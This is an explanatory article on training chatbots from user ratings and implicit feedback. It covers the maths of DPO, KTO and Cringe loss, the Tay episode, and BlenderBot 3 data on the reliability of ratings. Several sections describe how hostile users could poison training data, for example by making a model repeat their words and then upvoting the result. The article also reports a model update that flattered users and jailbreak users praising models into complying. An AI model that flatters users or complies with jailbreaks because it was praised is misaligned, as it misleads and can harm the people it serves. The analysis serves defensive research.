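# Training dialogue models on user feedback, and the risk of learning from hostile users

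## What does it mean to train a dialogue model on its users' feedback?

A dialogue model is a language model trained to converse with people, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Once the model is released, its users show what worked and what failed when they rate answers, correct mistakes, rephrase a question that went wrong, or give up and leave. Training on user feedback means using records of these reactions to change the model, so that later versions give more of the answers people approved of and fewer of those they disliked.

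One model usually serves all users, so one person's feedback can affect what the model tells others. Most people who give feedback mean well, some click without thinking, and a few want to make the model say something false or vile. In 2022, researchers at Meta AI proposed methods that estimate how much to trust each user, then discount or drop feedback from those who score badly. These methods are user-weighting schemes, and judging them requires some understanding of how feedback changes a model.

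### The path of one thumbs-up

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to get a wine stain out of a wool jumper, likes the answer and taps the thumbs-up icon. The tap is explicit feedback, a judgement that the user gives on purpose. According to OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation that goes with a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. Under both policies, a rating makes a conversation available for training but doesn't guarantee that the company will train on it.

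When a user rates a reply, the rating joins a large pool of others, which the developer uses to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input. The largest version of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta AI put on a public website in August 2022, had about 175 billion weights. A training algorithm measures how far the model's output is from what the training data call for, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this over many examples. Fine-tuning means taking a model that already works and training it further on a smaller, more specific body of data.

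Developers can use thumbs-up ratings in fine-tuning directly or indirectly. In the direct method, they train the dialogue model on the rated answers themselves. In the indirect method, they first train a separate reward model to predict the score a person would give, then use its predictions to grade new answers that no person has seen. Both are forms of preference tuning, which makes approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. A reward model lets developers apply a limited number of human judgements to many more answers, but it also carries the raters' errors into conversations they had no part in.

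*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the full loop of training, testing and release for Composer, a coding model made by the company Cursor. Software on the user's side records how people respond to the model, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (fragments of words) from these interactions into reward signals. It then computes a change to all the weights, tests the new version to catch anything that got worse, and releases it. Much of the feedback is implicit, meaning that the developer infers it from users' behaviour. For instance, Cursor looks at whether the model's edits remain in the user's code and whether the user's next message sounds dissatisfied. In Cursor's own comparison of versions on live users, edits that remained rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

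After training, the thumbs-up for the stain remover no longer exists as a separate item in the model. It has helped, very slightly, to shift a very large number of weights, and nobody can isolate its effect. A developer who finds a bad rating before training can delete it from the dataset, but after training the usual remedy is to go back to an earlier version of the model.

### Memory is something else

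Many chat products also remember things about a user from one conversation to the next. This is different from training, though the two are easily confused. BlenderBot 3, for example, stored its memories as plain text. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who mentions that their cat is black. The system writes a short note, "I have a black cat", into a store, and later in the conversation it may fetch the note and add it to the model's input, without changing the weights.

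The same goes for a correction in mid-conversation. A model may well give a better answer after a user points out a mistake, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that the improvement disappears once the feedback is no longer in the input. ChatGPT's settings reflect this separation by putting the controls for memory and for model improvement in different menus, according to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*.

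A hostile user's lie affects only that user if it is stored in their own memory, but it can affect everyone who talks to the next version if it changes the shared weights. Training on feedback doesn't always change shared weights, since a developer can also give each user a private set. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies small models meant to run on a personal device, each with a small add-on set of weights that the system retrains every night on that day's work. Such a model can still learn the wrong thing, but the damage is limited to that device.

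### Batches and continuous updating

Shuster and colleagues train BlenderBot 3 in successive large batches and do not update it while it is talking to people. They explain this in a footnote to the full title of their report, which calls the chatbot an agent that "continually" learns. Without the footnote, the word might suggest that the model learns from each remark as someone makes it. Meta AI's public announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), describes the same cycle of collecting feedback, improving the model and redeploying it.

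Training in batches gives the developer time to inspect the data, exclude suspicious users and test the result. Cursor has cut that time to about five hours so that it can release several versions of Composer in a day. This is close to continuous training, but Cursor still uses batches because, according to Jackson and colleagues, the signal from users is noisy and training needs a lot of it at once to make progress. Five hours is enough for automated tests, but careful human review of who sent the feedback would be much harder to fit in.

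Research has often not gone even this far. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for learning from ordinary users' conversations, but its experiments used a fixed dataset. The paper describes a deployed model that keeps updating on its own conversations as a next step, and predicts major gains from it.

### Organic users and paid annotators

Organic users are people who use a deployed system for their own purposes. The traditional alternative to learning from them is to pay annotators, either experts or crowdworkers who take on small tasks through an online marketplace. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that paid work is expensive and the pool of workers is limited. Users of a popular product provide feedback all day at little extra cost.

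Even with more money for annotators, developers would have another reason to want user feedback. Annotators follow instructions, so the instructions largely determine the data. Shuster and colleagues doubt that data gathered this way will match the changing wishes of the people who actually use the system. Cursor ran into a similar problem with simulation. Its engineers found it much easier to simulate the computer a coding model works on than the person giving it instructions, and training on real users removes the need to simulate that person.

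Researchers who pay for labels have more control over their quality. When Ju and colleagues needed reliable labels for messages from the BlenderBot 3 website, they first made crowdworkers pass a qualification test of five conversations. They then hid a conversation with a known answer in each worker's assignment and discarded everything from workers who got it wrong. Three workers judged each message, and the majority decided its label. Researchers can apply hardly any of these checks to the public. A person who taps an icon on a chatbot has read no instructions and passed no test, and may never rate anything again.

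Whoever runs the project can also identify annotators, at least as accounts with a work record and pay to lose. Organic users are harder to identify when their privacy is protected. Anthropic, for example, removes the link between feedback and the user's ID before using it, and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. This protection is reasonable, but user weighting relies on many judgements from the same person, so it can't work unless an anonymous key still links those judgements.

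### Three ways for feedback to go wrong

Some users are **careless**. They tap the wrong icon or rate an answer without reading it. Ju and colleagues model a careless user as one who sometimes picks a label at random, and with only two labels, a random pick is right about half the time. These mistakes make the data less informative, but they aren't aimed at any particular result, and many of them offset one another in a large dataset.

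A **malicious** user knows the right answer and gives the wrong one, for example by marking an abusive message as safe. These errors may not cancel out, because the user can push in the same direction every time. If the user is trying to change what the model later says to others, this is feedback poisoning. Ju and colleagues use "troll" for both careless and malicious users, and "helper" for a user who labels correctly and in good faith. Using one word for both is convenient for designing a filter, but it hides a large difference between the kinds of errors the filter has to catch.

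Users can sincerely approve of a bad answer. Someone who asks whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine might get an encouraging yes and tap thumbs-up. The rating is honest, but the answer may do serious harm. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025, which flattered its users, is the best-known case of a model drifting towards what pleases people. Kongsilp measured a milder form of the problem in a customer service simulation, where customers could see the conversation but not the database where the agent was supposed to work. They often thanked the agent for jobs it had failed to do. A separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it passed on for training were still failures. Because the customers were simulated and the models were very small, that figure doesn't estimate how often real people make this mistake, but real users also can't report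 failures they don't know about.

User weighting can target an unreliable user in the first two cases, but in the third there may not be one. The person who approved of the medical advice could have always rated honestly, and a scheme that weights users by their honesty would give that thumbs-up full weight.

### Tay

The standard example of malicious users, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, is older than any of these systems. Released on 23 March 2016, Tay imitated the way 18- to 24-year-olds write on social media and, as Fortune (2016) reported, talked to people on Twitter, GroupMe and Kik. Its tagline, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), was "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets." In less than 24 hours it was producing racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets, and Microsoft shut it down.

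Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. The company first called Tay a machine learning project and said that "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*). A spokesperson then blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, published an apology. He wrote that his team had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but that some people had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay" in a coordinated attack. He said Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

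Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, did not think this went far enough. They class Tay as learning software, meaning software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. In their view such software always has a vulnerability of the kind Lee described, because its developers cannot know how it will behave once the public has helped shape it. They argue that developers should therefore expect the attack and take more care than the makers of ordinary software. Developers should control what the system learns from at the start, submit to outside review like that which universities require for experiments on people, be open about what they do not know, and test for longer. Human monitoring during the first day, they add, would have kept the tweets from the public and deprived the attackers of an audience. They also observe that Tay could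 not judge the credibility of the people who wrote to it, and might have avoided learning bad behavior if it could. Meta AI tested this idea five years later, in the form of user weighting.

The argument assumes that Tay learned from its attackers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the story's fame suggests. Most accounts say it did; the Future of Life Institute's article, for example, says Tay absorbed the language of the tweets it received. But Tay's own About page, as quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, listed its primary source as anonymised public data that the team had cleaned and filtered, alongside material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. All of this material predates the launch. Microsoft also said that Tay could build a simple profile of a user and that it might keep anonymised conversations for up to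 a year, according to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*. However, a chatbot can remember details about a user, and its conversations can be stored, without the model being trained on either.

Tay also repeated users' words when told to "repeat after me", which required no learning. Exploring Possibility Space (2016) collected evidence from tweets and a message board that users were exploiting this feature. The Verge searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the worst were copied from users. *Repeat After Me*, by flyingpenguin, goes further and argues that users had found a back door, and that nobody "turned" Tay by teaching it.

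Copying does not explain all of Tay's offensive replies. A reporter for MIT Technology Review got one about Taylor Swift with little provocation, and The Guardian reported that Tay answered a question about the comedian Ricky Gervais with a remark about Hitler. Tay may have learned to give such replies from that day's users, or the replies may have come from offensive material in its original data. The system may also have stored users' phrases and recombined them without any change to its weights. The last explanation is close to that of MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), which questions whether "learning" is the right word for a process of "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words".

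None of these accounts documents a change to Tay's weights while it was online. Microsoft gave no technical details at launch, and Miller and colleagues worked from Lee's post and press reports. Ju and colleagues nevertheless cite the Miller paper on users who deliberately try to teach a chatbot bad behaviour. Tay shows that such users exist and can organise within hours, but it is poor evidence that hostile feedback can retrain a model, because that feedback may never have retrained Tay.

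## How does a rating or a reply change the model's weights?

A training example for a dialogue model has a prompt (the conversation so far), a response and, in some methods, a label that marks the response as good or bad. Users always write part of the prompt. Depending on the method, they may also write the response or supply the label, and this determines how much harm a hostile user could do to a model that learns from the public, which Tay may not have done.

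Developers can train a dialogue model to imitate what users write. They can also train a reward model on users' ratings and optimise the dialogue model against it, or train the dialogue model on the ratings directly. If users give no ratings, developers can try to infer approval from what users do next.

### Imitating the user

Imitation uses the user's own messages as examples of good conversation. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. For each token in the user's message, the training algorithm computes −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This number, the cross-entropy loss, is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The algorithm shifts the weights to reduce the loss, which makes the model more likely to produce the same words in similar conversations.

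*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that learns by imitation. A separate classifier reads each user message and estimates how satisfied the user is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is above 0.5, the system stores the message as a response to imitate. If it is below 0.5, the chatbot writes "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and stores the answer as a correction, which the model learns to predict. The developers periodically retrain the model on both kinds of example and its original data.

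This chatbot picked its replies from a stored list, so the researchers measured how often it ranked the right reply first among 20 candidates. It did so 30.3% of the time after training on 20,000 examples of people talking to each other. Adding 60,000 imitated messages and 60,000 corrections raised this to 39.7%. The gain was much smaller for a model that started with 131,000 examples, from 44.7% to 46.3%. Training on 20,000 corrections helped about as much as training on 60,000 imitated messages, probably because each correction addressed a mistake the model had just made. Training the chatbot on its own messages made it worse, even when the researchers kept only those that seemed to have satisfied the user.

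Training a model to imitate its users works for small talk, where both sides play the same role. It doesn't suit an assistant, because users mostly give instructions and don't want instructions back, as Xu, Ju and colleagues point out in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023).

With imitation, a hostile user controls the text that the model learns to produce. A satisfaction classifier offers little protection because it detects displeasure, and a cheerfully worded lie shows none. Asking for corrections is riskier still, because anyone who acts annoyed can dictate what the chatbot should have said. Hancock and colleagues did not test these risks. Their users were paid crowdworkers, and although some wrote poor answers, the researchers reported no organised attempt to corrupt the model.

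### Optimising against a reward model

A user who rates a reply has judged it but has not written a better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard way to train a reward model, in which people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each response a score, and training adjusts the scores until this formula fits people's choices as well as possible:

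probability that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ = σ( score(x, y⁺) − score(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the response people chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. The logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and if y⁺ scores 3 points higher than y⁻, the probability is about 0.95.

Next, the dialogue model writes new responses and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the dialogue model's weights to increase the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is β, a number the developer chooses, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. Without the penalty, the dialogue model could drift towards unusual responses that the reward model wasn't trained to score.

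A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response, so the reward model can be a classifier that predicts whether people will call a response good or bad. Xu and colleagues trained one on 94,428 ratings from BlenderBot 3's users. They tested it on messages that three crowdworkers had all judged the same way, and its predictions matched their judgement 80.7% of the time. A classifier trained on just 22,928 crowdworker judgements reached 88.8%.

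A hostile user of such a system controls the prompt and the label, while the dialogue model writes the response. The label affects the dialogue model only through the reward model. A single false rating may have no noticeable effect if many honest users have rated similar replies. But if a group keeps approving one type of reply, the reward model may learn to score that type highly in other users' conversations too.

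A user who controls the prompt can also partly control the response. If they get the model to repeat their words, as Tay's users did, and then tap thumbs-up, they have in effect written the whole training example.

### Training directly on ratings

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues propose, does away with the separate reward model. Its starting point is the same objective, a high score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. This objective has an exact solution, which the researchers rearrange to express the score in terms of probabilities:

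score(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

In this equation π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x. The probability from the reference model, a frozen copy made before this stage of training, is π₀(y|x). Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too expensive to compute. But Z(x) is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. With r(x, y) as shorthand for log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ], the loss for one pair is:

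DPO loss = −log σ( β r(x, y⁺) − β r(x, y⁻) )

The training algorithm averages the loss over all pairs. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than under the reference model. DPO suits pairs because its derivation depends on subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, and a single thumbs-up rates only one response.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, found a way to use single ratings. They took the idea from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, according to which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) compares a response with such a point, z₀, instead of with a second response. *SLIME* (2026) sets out the loss case by case:

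KTO loss for a liked response = λ₊ [ 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ) ]

KTO loss for a disliked response = λ₋ σ( β(r − z₀) )

The term r, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call the reward, is the same log-ratio as in DPO. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ set how much liked and disliked responses count, and both are 1 by default. A larger β makes the effect of a rating level off sooner as r moves away from z₀. This reference point, z₀, is the average r of all the responses the model might now give, which equals the KL divergence from the reference model. Computing it exactly would be slow, so the researchers estimate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with a response to a different prompt, averaging the r values, and replacing a negative average with zero.

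Each term in the KTO loss needs only one response and one rating, which is what a thumbs icon provides. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for such data, especially when likes and dislikes are unequal in number, but they expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent pairs. In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights. It still beat DPO on a 7-billion-weight model after they discarded 90% of the liked responses. However, they got their single ratings by splitting existing research datasets, so the results do not show how well KTO works on ratings from a live product.

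When there are ten disliked responses for each liked one, the recommendation is to raise λ₊, the weight on liked responses, to between 10 and 15 to make up for the scarce likes. This would give a false thumbs-up the same boost as a sincere one.

### One thumbs-up in numbers

Take the thumbs-up for the wine-stain answer, with β at its usual value of 0.1 and λ₊ at 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to r measures how hard this rating pulls on the model. Its size is:

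β × σ( β(r − z₀) ) × [ 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ) ]

If r equals z₀, both σ terms are 0.5 and the size of the pull is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. If r is 30 above z₀, then β(r − z₀) is 3, σ(3) is about 0.953, and the size is 0.1 × 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.0045, which is less than a fifth as large. The training algorithm then converts the pull into small changes to the weights that make the answer more likely.

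A long answer can reach a lead of 30 through a modest change in each token's probability, because r adds up over the tokens. If z₀ is close to zero, a lead of 30 means that the whole answer is about ten trillion times as likely as it was under the reference model. In an answer of 100 tokens, each token needs to be only about 1.35 times as likely as before.

Further thumbs-ups therefore have little effect on an answer that training has already made much more likely. This depends on how much more likely the answer is than it was under the reference model, not on how often the model gives it. A stock reply that both models give nearly every time has an r near zero, so a thumbs-up for it still has almost the full 0.025, even though the reply's probability has little room to rise.

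KTO also produces a small gradient for a liked answer that training has made very unlikely. When r is 30 below z₀, the gradient's size is again 0.0045. Ethayarajh and colleagues see a possible benefit in this, because such an answer may be mislabelled, but they warn that KTO may also learn little from sound examples that are hard to learn. DPO does the opposite. With the same β, its gradient with respect to the difference between the two r values is 0.05 when they are equal and about 0.095 when the model has come to favour the rejected response by 30. A false preference that contradicts what the model has learned therefore produces a larger gradient under DPO and a smaller one under KTO.

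This gives little protection against trolls. When training starts, the model and its reference copy are identical, so r is zero for every response, and an abusive reply with a troll's thumbs-up gets the same 0.025 as the stain remover. Later, if users disagree about the same prompt, KTO with equal weights favours the majority. Trolls will usually be outnumbered on a common question, but a troll may be the only person who rates replies to an obscure one.

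### Learning from a thumbs-down

A thumbs-down marks a response as bad without supplying a better one. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, get the alternative from the model itself. At each token of the disliked response, the algorithm looks at the tokens to which the model gives the highest scores, leaves out the disliked one, and picks another at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. It then computes:

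Cringe loss = log( 1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺) )

Here s⁻ is the model's score for the disliked token and s⁺ its score for the alternative, before it converts scores into probabilities. The loss is about 0.7 when the two scores are equal and falls below 0.01 once the alternative is 5 ahead. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-down to "Soak the jumper in bleach". For the last word, the algorithm might pick "vinegar" as the alternative and shift the weights to raise its score relative to that of "bleach". It also shifts the weights against "soak" and "jumper", which were fine, because the rating doesn't show which word was the problem.

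The model trains on liked responses with ordinary cross-entropy loss. The total loss adds α times the Cringe loss, where α sets how much the disliked responses count. An older method, unlikelihood training, only lowers the disliked token's probability, without choosing a token to replace it. Adolphs and colleagues also repeat the process. The trained model writes new responses to the same prompts, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the researchers train on the enlarged dataset.

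A hostile user can make the model less likely to give good answers by rating them thumbs-down, but can't choose what replaces those answers, because the alternatives come from the model's own predictions. To promote a particular statement, the user would do better to get the model to produce it and then give it a thumbs-up.

### Inferring approval from behaviour

Most chatbot messages are never rated, but users reply to many of them. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, derived labels from what BlenderBot 3's users did after each of 3.1 million chatbot messages. One version counted a message as good if the user replied at all, and another if the reply had at least 20 words. Other versions required a reply of at least five words with a positive or joyful tone, as judged by existing classifiers. For each version, the researchers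 trained a new classifier to predict the label from the conversation up to that point. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate messages and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This changed what users would see but not the dialogue model's weights. The same labels could also be used for DPO or reinforcement learning, which the researchers leave for later work.

Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with those of the original chatbot. The 20-word signal did best, with a win rate 12 percentage points above its loss rate, followed by joy at 9.5 points. Selecting for any reply at all did not help (−1 point).

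The choice of signal also affected how often the chatbot was controversial or unfriendly. A language model labelled 17% of the chatbot's original replies controversial and 9% unfriendly. Selecting for any user reply raised these figures to 24.5% and 12.5%. The 20-word signal left controversial replies at 17% but raised unfriendly ones to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people is a way to make them answer. Selecting for joy lowered the figures to 8.5% controversial and 6% unfriendly.

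When the label comes from behavioural signals, a hostile user still controls both the prompt and the label, and can set the label without touching a rating icon. Under the 20-word rule, a troll could endorse an abusive message by answering it at length. An honest user could do the same by accident, since a long, angry complaint also counts as approval.

Other researchers use the content of the user's next message instead of reducing it to good or bad. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* classifies 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, as renewed attempts at a request that include feedback. Only 1.25% express praise or satisfaction. Its method has the model rewrite the unsatisfactory response using the feedback, then treats the rewrite as y⁺ and the original as y⁻. This produces pairs for DPO without anyone having to compare two answers.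 The method discards rewrites that a reward model scores below the original, but the scores depend partly on a summary of that user's past preferences, so a persistent troll might influence this check too.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, drop the pairs as well. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains: "I said YES or NO only." The method adds the complaint to the prompt, with an instruction to use it as a guide, and recomputes the probability of each token in the original response. For each token, the training signal is:

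log[ probability with the complaint / probability without it ]

Adding the complaint to the prompt makes the words after "YES" less likely, so their signal is negative. Training then lowers their probability in the ordinary model, which won't have the complaint in its prompt next time. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised an 8-billion-weight model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, from 49.3% to 51.9%. A 4-billion-weight model gained more on AlpacaEval, but its score on a set of hard maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

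This method gives a hostile user considerable influence over the training target, because the user's message goes into the prompt as guidance. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method optimises the model for whatever the user in the conversation wants, which is good when the user is honest. They also report that the signal is robust to irrelevant follow-ups, but a hostile follow-up can be relevant.

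### A comparison on one model

Xu and colleagues tried several of these methods while developing BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3. Using a version with 3 billion weights, they measured the share of its replies that their reward model classified as good and the word overlap (F1) between its replies and those written by experts. The full reward model in the table had learned from user ratings, crowdworker judgements and safety datasets.

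| Data added to training | Judged good by the reward model | Overlap with expert replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All user messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All chatbot messages | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Chatbot messages with raw user ratings | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Labels from a reward model trained on user ratings | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Labels from the full reward model, liked messages only | 90.3% | 16.64 |
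| Labels from the full reward model, liked and disliked | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, two rounds | 94.5% | 17.76 |

The text of the paper gives 90.4% for two rounds, probably by mistake, since that is the figure for one round.

Imitating all users made the model worse on both measures. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the users' messages were poor or even toxic, and that the tests evaluated only the chatbot's side of the conversation. Reward models helped more than raw ratings, partly because they could label every message, while users had rated fewer than 5% of the chatbot's messages. The Cringe loss for disliked messages added 0.1 points to the reward model's score, but it made a clearer difference to the overlap with expert replies.

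The first column of results is partly circular. In the last three rows, the same reward model labelled the training data and graded the outcome, so a higher figure may only mean that the dialogue model learned to write replies that this reward model scores highly. The row before them has a milder version of this problem, because both reward models were trained on the same users' ratings. Overlap with expert replies is a more independent check, and it shows small gains. People did prefer the final, full-size BlenderBot 3x, judging 94.4% of its responses good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. That comparison covers all the changes at once, so it can't show which method caused the improvement.

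Training directly on users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the reward model's score by 1.8 points but reduced the overlap with expert replies to the lowest figure in the table. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that this training improved the model.

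## How reliable is the feedback that real users give?

Raw ratings may have done little to improve BlenderBot 3 because there were too few, because many were wrong, or both. Meta AI released the conversations and ratings, so researchers can investigate both explanations.

### A small share of users does the rating

Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations that adults in the United States had with the chatbot between 5 August and 17 November 2022. Of these users, 31% rated something, and 19% of conversations contained at least one rating. Users liked 2.26% of the chatbot's messages and disliked about 2.2%, so more than 95% of its messages had no rating.

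Conversations averaged about 12 chatbot messages and half a rating. Someone who rated all 12 messages in one conversation would have supplied as many ratings as 22 average conversations. A user who rates often therefore has far more influence on the training data than a typical user, whether the ratings are careful, careless or malicious.

Users seldom reported offensive replies. They marked 0.1% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, while crowdworkers judged 1.1% of a sample to be inappropriate. The design of the feedback buttons may partly explain the difference. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for unhelpful answers. In scenarios they considered harmful, however, some looked for another way to report the problem because they saw the buttons as a simple vote.

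Ratings have remained scarce since BlenderBot 3. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined how 372 Google developers used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks in spring 2025. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%. A language model that checked their next messages for signs of pleasure or annoyance found them in about 8%. Nam and colleagues caution that both measures capture the developer's satisfaction, and a developer can be satisfied with code that is subtly wrong.

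### What counts as a hostile conversation

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether hostile users gave worse feedback. They ran every conversation through the safety classifier that BlenderBot 3 was already using to block offensive replies. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. About 60,000 conversations, or 26%, were adversarial by this rule.

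The researchers call the split "relatively arbitrary", and the adversarial share depends heavily on the threshold. In a conversation of average length (23 messages), two flagged messages are enough to exceed 5%. With a 2% threshold, one is enough, and the adversarial share rises to 42%. With a 1% threshold, it rises to 47%.

The classifier was also unreliable on this material. It scored 51 out of 100 on F1, a measure that reflects both missed offences and false alarms. The score was low partly because the classifier had already blocked the offensive replies it could detect, so the only offensive replies left were those it had missed.

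Most importantly, the rule measures how hostile a user's messages are, not whether their ratings are false. A user can swear at a chatbot and still rate its replies honestly, and a manipulator can write politely, repeatedly mark bad answers as good, and be placed in the standard group.

The share of hostile users also depends on how people hear about a chatbot. Before the public launch, Meta AI brought in a small number of users through advertisements, and far fewer of their conversations were adversarial. After the press coverage and social media posts, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive.

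### Crowdworkers check the ratings

To test users' ratings, Xu and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to judge each of several thousand chatbot messages and took the majority view. The table gives the share of messages judged good, grouped by what the user had done.

| User's reaction to the message | Judged good, standard conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
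| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Marked inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Marked nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked for another reason | 71.1% | 65.9% |

Of the messages that users liked, 91.7% were good, compared with 84.8% of the messages that nobody rated. Most of the chatbot's messages were good anyway, so a thumbs-up adds only a little information. These figures imply that in standard conversations a good message was about twice as likely as a bad one to get a thumbs-up. In adversarial conversations the ratio was only about 1.3, compared with the 1 that random tapping would produce.

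A thumbs-down is more informative, since it lowers the chance that a message is good from about 80% to about 50%. But crowdworkers still saw nothing wrong with roughly half of the messages that users disliked.

Some of this disagreement is probably the crowdworkers' fault, since they were reading a stranger's conversation and may not have known what the user wanted from it. Xu and colleagues take the high rates of disagreement as a sign that conversational replies are hard to assess.

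The researchers suggest that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine, because hostile users wrote much worse messages but gave only somewhat worse ratings. Crowdworkers judged 75.4% of users' messages good in standard conversations and 45.5% in adversarial ones, a gap of about 30 percentage points. For the chatbot messages that users liked, the gap was 11 points.

This is plausible. If most of these users had been approving bad messages on purpose, crowdworkers would have rejected far more than 19.1% of the liked messages. But genuine feedback can still be of little use for training. Someone who enjoys provoking a chatbot may honestly like its rudest reply, and a ratio of 1.3 suggests that likes from adversarial conversations did little to separate good messages from bad ones. The averages would also hide a small organised group, because a few hundred false likes would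 barely change a total of more than 50,000.

Xu and colleagues also report that a reward model trained on just 1,931 crowdworker labels agreed with crowdworkers 82.5% of the time, slightly more often than one trained on about 80,000 user ratings. The test favours the crowdworker labels because it treats crowdworkers' judgements as correct, but it still took far more user ratings to get a similar result.

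### Praise for harmful answers

More recent evidence comes mostly from what users write, because large public collections of conversations contain few explicit ratings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two of these collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The LMSYS conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, so many of its users are testing a model rather than trying to get something done. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label users' follow-up messages as praise, complaint or neither.

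In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than prompts picked at random. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, in which the user praised the model to encourage it to go further. These users may not have been thinking about training at all, but a developer who trained on their praise would reward the model for complying.

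It is unclear how common this is. When Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own, only about a quarter of the messages it had labeled as praise were actually praise. Their toxicity comparison therefore uses a very mixed sample, and they identified the jailbreak pattern through their own reading.

The opposite problem is a user complaining about a correct refusal. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses, whether the user then complained, praised the response or did neither, so refusals cannot explain most complaints. But even rare feedback can do a lot of damage. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 186,000 WildChat responses, with labels inferred from users' next messages. They used another language model to look for complaints about justified refusals, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3%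 of the data.

Without this correction, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. It had apparently learned that users dislike refusals, whatever the reason. The accuracy on proper refusals was fragile in general, since it also fell, to 68.3%, when the researchers left out an unrelated step that added positive labels. Still, the users behind those 572 complaints had not coordinated, and most were presumably just annoyed.

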